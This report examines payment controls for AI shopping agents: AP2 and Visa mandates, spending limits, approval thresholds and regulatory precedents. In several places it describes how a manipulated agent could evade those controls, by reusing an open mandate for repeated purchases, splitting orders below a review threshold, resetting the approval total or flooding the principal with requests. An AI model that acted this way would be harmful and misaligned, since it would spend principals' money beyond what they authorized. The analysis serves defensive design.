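When the agent requests a payment credential, it has to state the amount and the merchant's name, website and country. Visa says it checks this request against the customer's original instruction, and later checks the merchant's authorization request against what the agent asked for. Suppose the customer set a $150 limit. If the agent requested a credential for $190, it would fail the first check. If the agent got a credential for $140 and the store then tried to charge $190, the second check should catch the difference.

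The list of products is optional in the credential request. Without it, Visa can compare amounts and merchants but can't check product details, such as whether a pair of shoes is size 10.5.

Matching merchants is also difficult because the agent might identify a store by its website, while the store's bank uses an account number and the name of a parent company. Visa acknowledges in its overview that the system needs a way to link these identifiers. Matching that is too strict would block legitimate purchases, but if it is too loose, the agent could pay a different seller.

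A customer can change the spending limit after submitting an instruction. The agent sends the change with details of how and when the customer confirmed their identity. The guide requires an identifier from the customer's authentication to cancel an instruction but makes it optional for changing the limit, even though raising the limit is riskier than canceling. Visa may run other checks on these requests, but a developer can require a new passkey confirmation for every increase.

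### Live payments and pilots

Approved developers can use Visa's Intelligent Commerce for real payments. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. The version for merchants' own websites is less mature. Visa labeled its September 2025 release a pilot, and the guide's December revision still warned that the passkey service might contain bugs or unfinished work. Bank of America's documentation is also tagged "pilot".

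Mastercard Agent Pay registers and authenticates agents before they transact on the network, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. It also has software interfaces for the principal's instructions. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) gives the examples of reordering groceries, booking travel within a budget and buying an item in the right size. A program can check whether spending is within a budget from payment amounts alone, but it needs details of the item to check the size.

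Public evidence of live use is more limited for Mastercard. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions across Australia and New Zealand in April 2026. These transactions suggest that the system can handle real payments, but they don't show that many businesses use it.

### How an AP2 purchase works

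Visa stores the principal's instruction in its own system. In AP2, the agent carries the instruction as a signed document, and each party checks the part that concerns it. The current version, 0.2, uses a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay. An open mandate states limits, and a closed one covers a specific purchase.

Take the principal who wants wireless headphones for no more than $120 and won't be present when the agent buys them:

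1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for the headphones and an open payment mandate for up to $120.
2. A trusted screen shows both to the principal, who signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent that copied them couldn't use them.
3. The agent finds a pair for $110. The store sends it the final checkout with the store's own signature, so the agent can't alter the items or the price.
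4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the store's checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as a wallet company, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential. The card network may check the mandate too.
6. The store checks the checkout mandate and asks its payment processor to collect the money. The processor checks that the credential is for this checkout.

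If the principal is present, the trusted screen shows the final checkout instead, and the principal approves the closed mandates directly.

AP2 requires the trusted screen, which it calls a "trusted surface", to run on ordinary code without a language model. Otherwise a manipulated agent could display $120 while the principal signed a mandate for $1,200. But the screen can't be used to verify that the agent understood the request. If the principal asked for noise-canceling headphones and the agent left out the noise-canceling requirement, the signed mandate would allow an ordinary pair unless the principal caught the omission before signing.

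| Who checks | What they receive | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Payment mandate | Signatures, amount, payee and other payment limits |
| Store | Checkout mandate | Signatures, the store's own checkout and the limits on what the agent may buy |
| Store's payment processor | Payment credential | That the credential is for this checkout |

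The closed payment mandate contains only the hash of the checkout, not a list of items. The credential provider can therefore enforce the $120 limit, but it relies on the store to check that the item is "wireless headphones". A careless or dishonest store could skip that check and make the sale. The store has some reason to be careful, because both mandates can serve as evidence if the principal disputes the charge.

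AP2 also lets one company take several or all of its five roles, so a company could check its own agent's purchases. AP2 has no equivalent to the Market Access Rule's requirement of an independent supplier.

AP2 accepts a mandate signed by either the principal or an agent provider that the other parties trust. The signing key in the specification's example is named "agent-provider-key-1". When the provider signs, the store and the wallet are trusting it to have obtained the principal's consent. Someone who stole the provider's key might be able to create mandates that no principal had approved.

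### The limits a payment mandate can contain

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines these limits, among others:

| Field | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of one payment, in one currency | Up to $200 |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate | $1,000 |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times | Monthly, 12 times |
| Allowed payees | The merchants the agent may pay | One named store |
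| Allowed payment instruments | The cards or accounts the agent may use | One card |
| Execution date | When the payment may take place | March 31 to April 30 |
| Expiry | When the agent's permission ends | One hour after signing |

The amount range caps each purchase, and the budget caps total spending. An agent that renews a $15 subscription could have an amount range of up to $15 and a recurrence of 12 monthly payments, which together limit its spending to $180.

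The specification allows a payment if the maximum number of occurrences is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". With a limit of 12, a program that includes the current payment in the count stops after 12 payments. If it counts only earlier payments, it will allow a thirteenth, because 12 earlier payments still meet the condition, and the total will reach $195.

When an open mandate expires, the agent can no longer use it, but a closed mandate can set a later date for the payment itself. A principal who wants the money to leave by Friday therefore needs to limit the execution date as well as the expiry. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent time to finish its task.

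A list of allowed payees can reveal where a principal shops, so AP2 lets the agent show only the entry for the current purchase. If a mandate allows five stores, the credential provider sees the name of one and unreadable codes for the other four. The agent can't get around the list by hiding the name of the store it wants to pay, because the payment fails if the credential provider can't find that store among the allowed ones.

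AP2 can also tie a payment mandate to a particular open checkout mandate, so that an agent allowed to buy both headphones and printer ink cannot spend the headphone money on ink.

Developers can add other limits, but they have to define the fields and give exact rules for checking them. A limit such as "buy from a reputable store" would qualify only if someone defined "reputable" as a test that ordinary code can run.

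### A $199 payment under a $200 limit

In the specification's example, an open mandate lets an agent pay up to $200 to a store named Demo Merchant. The mandate starts at 02:12:37 UTC on April 28, 2026, and expires one hour later. Thirteen seconds after it starts, the agent signs a closed mandate to pay the store $199 with a card ending in 4242.

The first row below is the example itself. Each of the others changes one detail.

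| Amount | Payee | Time (UTC) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $199.00 | Demo Merchant | 02:12:50 | Passes |
| $200.01 | Demo Merchant | 02:12:50 | Fails: over the maximum |
| $199.00 | Another store | 02:12:50 | Fails: payee not allowed |
| $199.00 | Demo Merchant | 03:12:38 | Fails: mandate expired |

A payment of 199 euros would fail too, because the currency has to match. When a check fails, the credential provider sends the agent a signed receipt with an error instead of a payment credential. The agent can then look for a checkout that fits the limits and try again with the same open mandate.

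The example mandate doesn't restrict which card the agent may use, so the agent could choose the principal's everyday card over a capped virtual one. The mandate also has no budget and no recurrence limit.

### Who keeps the running total

The credential provider needs only the mandates to check a single payment's amount or payee. A budget is harder to enforce because the signed mandate doesn't change as the agent spends. After $900 of purchases, a $1,000 mandate still shows $1,000, so someone has to keep a record of the $900 already spent.

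Under AP2, every approved payment counts toward the budget, and any payment that would exceed it must be rejected. But several parties verify payment mandates, and the budget field doesn't specify which of them keeps the running total. If a principal has cards with two wallet companies and each keeps its own total, an agent with a $1,000 mandate could spend $1,000 through each, for a total of $2,000. The principal can prevent this by listing only one card as an allowed payment instrument, so that one company handles every payment.

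The rule also doesn't subtract payments that the merchant later cancels, so a program that follows it literally would count a canceled $150 hotel booking against the budget permanently. This wouldn't let the agent overspend, but it would make $150 of the budget unusable, and a principal might respond by setting a larger budget than the agent needs. As with any total cap, the program has to check the budget and reserve the money in one step.

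AP2 budgets don't reset periodically. Setting the recurrence field to "monthly" doesn't change this, because it only allows the agent to pay once a month. To allow several grocery orders a month, up to $300 in total, a principal can sign a new mandate each month with a $300 budget, on-demand recurrence and an expiry at the end of the month.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* uses a similar $300 grocery budget to explain why the card system needs a shared record. After three $70 purchases, the agent has $90 left, so a fourth purchase of $100 would exceed the limit, even though the card is valid and the store has done nothing wrong. The store can't detect this if the agent made the earlier purchases elsewhere.

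EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft solution on September 1. The draft's "Intent Services" would let issuers, merchants and other parties register a principal's instruction, look it up and update its status as the agent spends. Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, presents this as an addition to signed records such as Mastercard's, which prove what the principal authorized. EMVCo took comments until September 30, and nobody has to adopt the draft.

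A shared record of spending would reduce privacy somewhat. AP2 hides the names of other allowed stores from each verifier, but a service that adds up a grocery budget has to receive purchase information from every store. It could enforce the total by storing only the amounts, not the items.

### One mandate, several purchases

The $200 mandate in the example has no budget or recurrence limit, so it seems to allow only one purchase. To prevent a second, AP2 instructs the agent not to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt.

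The rule is weak because it relies on the agent to follow it, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent could ignore the rule and sign a new closed mandate for each purchase. Each payment would still be under $200, go to the allowed store and arrive before the expiry time. At one $199 purchase a minute, the agent could spend $11,940 in the hour.

The closed mandate in the example includes a nonce, a number meant for one use. The nonce helps the credential provider recognize a second copy of the same closed mandate, but the agent would put a new nonce in each new closed mandate, so the credential provider would have to recognize the open mandate instead. It could keep a list of the open mandates it has accepted and refuse to accept one twice unless it has a recurrence field. The store could run the same check on the open checkout mandate.

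If a payment fails but the rejection message is lost, even an honest agent isn't allowed to try again and has to ask the principal for a new mandate, which is inconvenient but better than paying twice.

Read literally, the rule forbids the repeat purchases that the recurrence field is meant to allow. After a successful monthly payment, the agent has received no rejection, so it could never make the next one. Developers presumably treat recurring mandates as an exception, but the specification should state this. Switching the rule off entirely to make subscriptions work would also leave single purchases without its protection.

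### Dollars or cents

AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents. In the full example, 20000 means $200.00 and the payment of 19900 is $199.00. But the short example for the amount-range field has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars.

A developer who copies the short example could create a limit that another company's software reads differently:

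| What the principal wants | Number in the mandate | How the verifier reads it | Limit the verifier applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20000 | Cents | $200 |
| $200 | 20000 | Dollars | $20,000 |
| $200 | 200.00 | Cents | $2 |
| $200 | 200.00 | Dollars | $200 |

Someone will soon notice a $2 limit, because nearly every purchase will fail. A $20,000 limit is more dangerous because normal purchases will go through, and the error may go unnoticed until the agent makes a very large one. The $20,000 error happens only if the verifier converts the payment from cents to dollars but not the limit. If it compares both amounts in cents, 19900 and 20000, the result is correct.

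Strict software would reject 100.50 because it isn't a whole number. Rejecting it is the safest response, but this check doesn't catch every mistake, since 200 is a whole number whether the developer meant dollars or cents.

AP2 defines the budget field even less clearly, as a "number" with no mention of cents, and gives 1000.00 as an example. Payments are in cents, so a program has to convert either the payments or the budget before comparing them. Otherwise, the first $199 payment will count as 19900 and exceed a budget of 1000.

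Companies can catch both errors with two test payments before they rely on each other's mandates. Under a $200 limit, a payment of $199 should pass and one of $201 should fail.

The specification has a similar inconsistency in the label that identifies a closed payment mandate. One passage requires "mandate.payment.1" and another "mandate.payment". Verifiers must match the label exactly, so two companies that followed different passages would reject each other's mandates. This would block legitimate payments but wouldn't let an agent overspend.

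### What Verifiable Intent adds

On March 5, 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, an open specification it developed with Google. It defines a tamper-resistant record of who authorized an agent, what they told it to do and what happened between the agent and the merchant. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, said the company would build it into Agent Pay in the following months.

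Much of Verifiable Intent resembles AP2, which also uses signed records and reveals only the details each party needs. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops passkey standards, says AP2 defines how a principal gives an agent permission and how the parties share that permission. He says Verifiable Intent defines evidence of it that an issuer, a card network or a merchant can check without relying on the agent company's own logs. Verifiable Intent also links the principal to a cryptographic key, often one protected by their device.

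Verifiable Intent is most useful to issuers. An issuer that received a request for $199 could check whether the principal had allowed a payment of up to $200 to that store. Verifiable Intent isn't limited to AP2, so an issuer could use the same check for agents that work with other protocols.

A record can stop a payment only if someone checks it before the issuer authorizes the payment, and a failed check blocks the payment. Fourez describes a less strict use for purchases made without the person present, in which merchants examine the record and decide whether to ask for further confirmation. A merchant eager to make the sale may not ask.

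### The move to the FIDO Alliance

The FIDO Alliance (2026) confirmed on April 28 that Google had contributed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. On the same day, Google released AP2 version 0.2, which added support for purchases made when the person is not present. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

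The alliance's payments working group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, is using both contributions as a starting point for new specifications. Because the two largest rivals lead the group, stores and issuers are more likely to need to support only one kind of mandate. A separate group works on how users authorize agents and how services recognize those agents. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

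Neither contribution was a finished FIDO standard when the alliance received it. The alliance said its members would review and develop both, which gives the members a chance to fix the unclear units and the rule on reusing mandates. In September, the alliance's chief executive was still calling on the industry to establish open standards, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). AP2 mandates include a version number, so verifiers will be able to tell old mandates from new ones if the fields change.

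OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol also separates the purchase from the payment. Its *Changelog* (2025) records a first release on September 29, 2025, with one specification for checkout and another for delegated payment. A store that accepts both this protocol and AP2 has to translate each one's limits correctly into its own system, and the confusion over cents in AP2 shows how easily a limit could change in translation.

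## Setting the value above which a person must approve

Even when a purchase is within the limits of a card or mandate, the principal may want to approve it first. Approving every request would defeat the purpose of delegating to an agent, as Wang points out, but a threshold that is too high lets expensive mistakes through. A principal can find a reasonable threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the amount it is likely to save.

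### The break-even price

Let x be the price of a purchase. The calculation needs four other quantities:

- r, the cost of one review, which is mostly the approver's time
- p, the probability that the purchase is wrong
- q, the share of wrong purchases that the approver catches
- u, the share of the price that the principal can't recover after a wrong purchase

Without a review, the expected loss is p × u × x. With one, the approver misses a share 1 − q of the wrong purchases, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × u × x, but the principal also pays r. The review saves the difference between the two losses, p × q × u × x. It is worth doing if this is more than r, which means that

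x > r / (p × q × u).

Suppose a review takes two minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour, so r is $1. One purchase in 50 is wrong (p = 0.02), the approver catches four out of five wrong purchases (q = 0.8), and the principal loses half the price of each one that gets through (u = 0.5). Then p × q × u is 0.008, and the threshold is $1 / 0.008 = $125. Reviewing a $200 purchase prevents an average loss of $1.60 for $1 of time, while reviewing a $60 purchase prevents an average loss of only 48 cents.

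These inputs are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | $125 |
| The approver catches 20% of errors | $500 |
| One purchase in ten is wrong | $25 |
| The principal can't recover any of the price | $62.50 |
| The principal recovers 90% of the price | $625 |
| The review takes ten minutes | $625 |

A careless approver should review fewer purchases, because a review that rarely catches anything usually isn't worth the time. Making the approver more accurate would be better than raising the threshold to $500.

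The error rate is the hardest input to estimate. In Visa's test with 22 shopping agents, 43% of trips didn't end in a suitable purchase or suggestion. If 43% of purchases were wrong, the threshold would be about $6, and a person would have to approve almost everything. But some of those trips may have ended without the agent trying to buy anything, so the error rate for purchases could be much lower.

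A principal can instead count the mistakes in the agent's own orders, but this takes a long time. Three wrong orders out of 150 suggest an error rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. The corresponding threshold would be about $40 for a 6% error rate and more than $600 for 0.4%. It makes sense to start near the low end and raise the threshold as the record grows.

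### Costs that the formula omits

Some harms have little to do with the price. A $12 medicine could be dangerous for the person taking it, and a $20 software license could give an unvetted supplier access to a company's files. If a wrong purchase also causes a fixed harm h that the approver could prevent, a review is worth doing when

x > (r / (p × q) − h) / u.

With the same inputs as before, r / (p × q) is $62.50. A fixed harm of $40 lowers the threshold from $125 to $45. If the harm is $62.50 or more, a person should approve every purchase of that kind.

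Reviews have costs besides the approver's time. If the approver wrongly stops 1% of good purchases and each mistake costs $20, the average review costs about 20 cents more and the threshold rises to about $150. A 5% chance of losing a $20 discount while waiting for an answer would add another dollar per review.

The formula treats the error rate as fixed, but a dishonest seller can price just below the threshold. The principal can reduce this risk by also sending the approver a random tenth of the purchases below the threshold. Ten $120 charges would then have a 65% chance of producing at least one review. The random reviews would cost an average of 10 cents per purchase and would also help the principal estimate the error rate.

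The formula uses averages, which is reasonable for losses the principal can easily afford. But a family with $900 in the bank shouldn't let an agent spend $600 without asking, even if the agent is so accurate that the break-even price is $1,000. The threshold should never be higher than the largest single loss the principal could comfortably bear.

### Ten purchases of $100

If an agent makes ten $100 purchases under a $125 threshold, it spends $1,000 without any review. According to the formula, this is the right result if the mistakes are unrelated, because ten reviews would cost $10 and save only $8 on average. But mistakes are often related, since an agent that misunderstood the task or got stuck in a loop may make the same one ten times. An agent may also split one large purchase into ten to avoid a review.

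A second threshold, on the total since the last approval, addresses this. Let T be the threshold for one purchase, C the cumulative threshold and A the value of the agent's purchases since a person last approved one. The program asks a person if

x > T or A + x > C.

After an approval, A returns to zero. With T at $125 and C at $300, the ten purchases go as follows:

| Purchase | Total since the last approval, including this one | Result |
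|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | $100, $200, $300 | Go through |
| 4th | $400 | Waits for approval |
| 5th to 7th | $100, $200, $300 | Go through |
| 8th | $400 | Waits for approval |
| 9th and 10th | $100, $200 | Go through |

Two approvals are enough to keep unreviewed spending from exceeding $300 at a time. The fourth request should also list the three earlier purchases, because the approver might otherwise see only an ordinary $100 order. The approver can't prevent those purchases but can return the items, if the store allows it, and stop the agent from repeating the mistake.

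C should therefore depend on how much the principal is willing to lose before someone checks. If half the price of wrong purchases is unrecoverable, a $300 threshold limits the loss between approvals to about $150. An agent that reaches a cumulative threshold can continue as soon as a person has checked its purchases, whereas a total cap would stop it for the rest of the month.

A manipulated agent that has spent $290 could exploit the reset by asking for approval of a harmless $15 purchase, which would set the total back to zero. The program can prevent this by resetting A only when the approver has confirmed the whole list of purchases, not just the latest one.

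When items are cheap, it is useful to limit the number of purchases as well as their value. An agent that keeps buying a $2 data file would need 150 purchases to reach $300, but a rule that requires approval after five purchases would interrupt it at $10. The limit would have to be far higher for an agent that legitimately buys thousands of files a day.

### Triggers other than price

Price is a convenient trigger for approval because every payment has one, but other facts about a purchase can also affect how likely a mistake is or how much it would cost. Most of them can be included in the same formula.

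**First payment to a seller.** The principal has no experience of whether the seller is honest or delivers on time. If the error rate with new sellers is 6% instead of 2%, the threshold falls from $125 to about $42. A fraudulent seller could still get approval for a $2 sale and then charge $120, which is below the $125 threshold. To prevent this, the program can request approval again when a payment is, say, more than three times the largest one a person has approved for that seller.

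Wang's wallet protocol, AESP, has a review for an agent's first payment under a policy. Once the agent has made one successful payment under that policy, paying a new seller doesn't trigger the review. A principal could have the first payment to each seller reviewed by writing a separate policy for each one, but only if no broader policy also allows the payment.

When an agent starts buying in a new category, the principal should treat its error rate there as unknown and require approval for the first few purchases. A year of buying printer paper correctly doesn't justify a high threshold for car seats, which the agent may choose badly.

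The first payment on a subscription can be much less than the total cost. A $15 monthly subscription is well under a $125 threshold but costs $180 over a year, and a free trial starts at zero. The program should compare the threshold with the full amount the principal is committing to pay. If the principal can cancel at any time but may forget, a year's cost is a cautious substitute.

When the principal can't recover any of an item's price, u is 100% and the threshold in the example falls to $62.50. An agent choosing between a $110 refundable hotel room and a $100 non-refundable one would need approval only for the cheaper room. It may choose the refundable room just to avoid asking, which is acceptable if the principal is happy to pay $10 for the option to cancel.

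A company may want to approve any switch away from a supplier it has vetted, such as the move to the $190 seller in the software renewal example. A threshold based only on price is less likely to trigger approval for that switch, because the new price is lower.

A fixed threshold can miss a small purchase at an unusually high price. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent*, a report from May 2026, describes a viral video of an agent that someone manipulated into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A $125 threshold would have required approval for that loaf, but not for one priced at $40. The agent could also ask for approval whenever an item costs more than twice what the principal last paid for it.

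Each trigger adds approval requests. If an agent makes 20 purchases a month, of which three are above $125 and five more meet other triggers, the five extra reviews cost $5 of the approver's time a month. The approver may also pay less attention to each request as requests increase. If the approver almost never changes or refuses the purchases that meet a trigger, that trigger is a good candidate for removal, unless it guards against a rare but serious harm.

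The party that runs the check also needs the relevant facts, so a store is better placed than a card issuer to flag non-refundable items. These facts shouldn't come from the agent, because a manipulated agent can classify a new seller as familiar.

### Thresholds in payment law

Payment regulators faced a similar problem before purchasing agents existed. They wanted people to prove their identity when paying, but not for every small or routine payment. Their rules are only a partial precedent for approval thresholds, because an identity check doesn't show whether a purchase is sensible.

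In the EU, a payer normally has to pass strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets payment providers skip this for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 for one payment and €150 or five payments since the last authentication.

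This closely resembles the pair of thresholds T and C, except that the €100 limit counts only earlier payments. Someone who has already spent €100 without authentication can make one more payment of up to €30, so the unauthenticated total can reach €130. The check in the previous example also counts the current purchase, so the total never exceeds C.

Another exemption in the same regulation lets the threshold depend on the error rate, as the break-even formula does. A provider that analyzes the risk of each payment can skip authentication for larger online card payments if its fraud rate is low enough:

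| Largest payment | Highest permitted fraud rate | Payment × fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The formula would give the same figure in every row of the last column if the cost and accuracy of a check and the recoverable share of the price stayed the same. The figures in the first two rows are close, but the third is much stricter. That may be sensible for large payments, where a single loss could be more than the payer can afford even if the average loss is acceptable.

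The EU rules also base authentication on factors other than price. A payer can put a seller on a list of trusted recipients and then pay it without authentication, but has to authenticate to create or change the list. A payer making a series of payments of the same amount to the same recipient has to authenticate only when setting up or changing the series. This exemption does not cover a subscription whose price changes.

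India has a separate threshold for recurring payments, such as subscriptions charged to a saved card. The customer passes an additional identity check when setting up the payments, and later charges up to the limit can go through without another one. The Reserve Bank of India raised the limit from ₹5,000 to ₹15,000 in June 2022. In December 2023 it set a limit of ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills. These payments often go to a familiar recipient, so a large amount is less suspicious than it would be at an unknown store.

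Neither the EU regulation nor these Indian circulars mention AI agents, so it is not always clear how they apply to agents' purchases. The EU's €30 exemption covers payments that the payer starts. If an agent's purchase counts as the payer's own, the agent could buy a €25 book without authentication but not a €110 pair of headphones. For online payments, EU authentication is also normally tied to a specific amount and recipient, which is difficult when the agent has a mandate to spend up to €120 at whichever store has the best headphones.

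The Indian threshold applies to a recurring payment the customer has set up with a merchant. It would suit an agent that manages a streaming subscription, but not one that buys different things from different stores each week. A principal can copy the structure of both rules without assuming that their exemptions cover an agent's purchases.

### What Walmart and the leading agents require

The companies behind the main consumer agents have mostly avoided choosing a threshold. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet require the user to confirm every purchase, effectively a threshold of zero. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet on October 21, 2026. The agent works in the background across the user's connected apps and can buy things online with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

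Asking every time may be reasonable while these products are new. Their developers have little data on how often agents buy the wrong thing, and a user who is already looking at a phone can confirm an order in a few seconds. If that time is worth 10 cents instead of $1, the threshold in the example falls to $12.50. A higher threshold may make sense when the agent would have to interrupt someone at work or finds a bargain at three in the morning.

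Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announces Agent Profiles, which give each agent its own profile in the customer's account. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy within a spending limit. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples of limits, and compares the arrangement to adding another cardholder to a credit card. Customers can delete a profile at any time.

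The feature went live about a month later. On November 23, KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* described Muse as the first agent to get its own profile and spending limit. The next day, PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reported that customers could use Muse to find deals through Walmart's Agent Gateway, a direct connection between agents and the store.

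Rijo (2026) observed in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that the announcement doesn't specify whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. An agent with a $100 limit could spend $900 on ten $90 orders if the limit applies per order, but could place only one such order a month if it applies per month. Customers should also find out whether an order above the limit fails or comes to them for approval.

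If the limits do apply per order, the formula gives the share of the agent's orders that would have to be wrong for each limit to make sense. With the other inputs from the example, that share is 5% for a $50 limit, 2.5% for a $100 limit and 1.25% for a $200 limit. Customers who can easily return purchases to a nearby store could choose a higher limit.

Agent Profiles may also help customers estimate the error rate. Orders placed through a profile appear separately from the customer's own, so the customer can count how many of the agent's purchases were wrong. When an agent signs in with the customer's login instead, all the orders appear in one list.

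Muse doesn't receive the customer's Walmart purchase history, according to Сизов (2026), *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart*. This protects the customer's privacy, but Muse may not be able to tell whether a household has bought from a category before. Walmart would be better placed to run a trigger that depends on that history. A customer who sets a spending limit at Walmart may still have to approve each order in Muse, because Meta has its own rule and the agent asks for approval as often as the stricter of the two requires.

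### Approval in finance departments

Companies have long required approval for payments that people make. In a survey reported by PYMNTS in November 2026, 57% of chief financial officers required either two approvals or a confirmation call before an outgoing payment was made. The question covered outgoing payments in general, so the figure doesn't show how many companies require two people to approve an agent's purchases.

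The formula suggests that a second approval should have a much higher threshold than the first. If each approver independently catches 80% of errors, the first leaves 20% and the second catches 80% of those, or 16% of all errors. With the other inputs unchanged, the second review is worth its cost only above

$1 / (0.02 × 0.16 × 0.5) = $625.

A company might therefore require one person's approval for purchases above $125 and two people's for those above $625. If the second approver tends to trust the first, the second review catches fewer errors and its threshold should be higher. However, requiring two approvals makes it harder for one dishonest employee to approve a fraudulent purchase, a benefit this calculation omits.

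A callback to the supplier can catch mistakes that a second approver would miss. If a criminal has changed the bank details on an invoice, both approvers may see the same false details, but the supplier can identify the change. The phone number has to come from the company's own records, because an agent that has read a forged invoice might supply the criminal's number.

In a separate study that PYMNTS cited, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity verification for high-value or high-risk payments. A company that considers risk as well as value can check a small payment to a new supplier while allowing a larger one to its landlord without checking it.

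### How many people would let an agent buy alone

Mastercard reports that 9% of consumers are open to an agent that buys independently within limits they set. The figure comes from a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries, which the report's notes appear to credit to the consulting firm Accenture. Mastercard's own research found that more than two thirds of consumers don't yet trust AI agents.

Mastercard has a commercial interest in how people interpret these numbers. It earns money when agents pay by card, and it offers the payment tokens and signed records of the customer's instructions that the report presents as ways to build trust. The 9% may still be right, but the survey can't show that these products would raise it.

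Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. EMARKETER cites an August YouGov poll in which 42% of US adults were somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it could guarantee the best possible price. No shopping agent can realistically guarantee that, so the share who would use an actual one is probably lower. The two surveys also covered different countries.

Data on what people choose when they have the option would be better evidence. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) concluded on December 3 that neither Walmart's approach nor Amazon's had yet shown that shoppers were ready to let an agent pay. Walmart could help by publishing how many customers choose a spending limit over approving each purchase, and how many later switch back.

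### When nobody answers

An approval threshold needs a rule for requests that go unanswered. Suppose an agent finds a $180 train ticket at 11 p.m. and the approver is asleep. The program could refuse the purchase immediately, keep the request open until someone answers, or keep it open until a deadline and then refuse it.

| Rule | At 11 p.m. | At 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusal | The agent gives up the ticket | The principal has to start again |
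| Open-ended delay | The request waits | The principal can approve it, but the ticket may now cost $230 |
| Expiry after 30 minutes | The request waits until 11:30 | The principal finds an expired request and can ask for a new search |

Expiry is usually the best of the three. The agent should include a deadline in the request, no later than the end of the seller's offer. AESP's review requests have both a deadline and a level of urgency. The program should never approve a purchase above the threshold just because the deadline has passed. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could send its request while the principal was asleep, and a seller could use a countdown clock to get past the threshold.

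An approval should cover only the seller, item and price that the approver saw. If the price of a ticket rises from $180 to $230 before the agent pays, the agent has to ask again. The approver can avoid some repeat requests by setting a limit slightly above the current price, such as $190 for the same ticket.

The program also needs a rule for whether a request awaiting approval counts against the budget. If it reserves the money when the agent asks, a $300 request can block half of a $600 budget all night. Reserving the money only after approval, as AESP does, lets the agent keep working, but other purchases may use up the budget in the meantime. The program then has to check the caps again when the approval arrives and may have to refuse a purchase that the principal has just approved.

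The agent shouldn't be free to resend an expired request every few minutes. Wang describes an attacker who triggers 50 review requests in 30 minutes, hoping the principal will start approving them without looking. AESP doesn't yet limit the rate of requests. A program could allow one reminder and then block the same purchase until the principal responds. It should count a slightly different basket from the same store as the same purchase.

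Refusal can also cause harm. If a request to renew car insurance expires while the principal is on vacation, the car may be uninsured. The principal can approve essential bills in advance, with a named recipient and a maximum amount, so that payment doesn't depend on a timely answer. A company can name a second approver who receives the request if the first hasn't responded within an hour.

An agent can make some refundable purchases before a person approves them. For example, if the price is below the threshold for refundable purchases, it could book a hotel room with free cancellation until Friday and ask the principal to confirm by Thursday. If nobody answers, ordinary code cancels the room. The cancellation could fail, so the principal should allow this only for amounts they could afford to lose.

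India's rules for recurring payments, by contrast, require the card issuer to notify the customer at least 24 hours before a charge, and the customer can opt out. If the customer does nothing, a charge within the limit goes ahead, while one above the limit needs the additional identity check. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for a subscription that the customer has already set up with a known merchant. It would be a poor rule for an agent's first purchase from a new store, because the purchase would go ahead even if the customer missed the notification.

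## What the approver sees, and why people approve mistakes

Human approval helps only if the approver notices what is wrong with the purchase. People approve many of the mistakes they are supposed to catch, partly because their screens make those mistakes hard to see. A well-documented case comes from a trading desk in London.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a customer's trade. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had one field for the value of the basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the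 system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the basket's value in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. The field had repeated the trader's own input, while other fields on the screen showed the true total.

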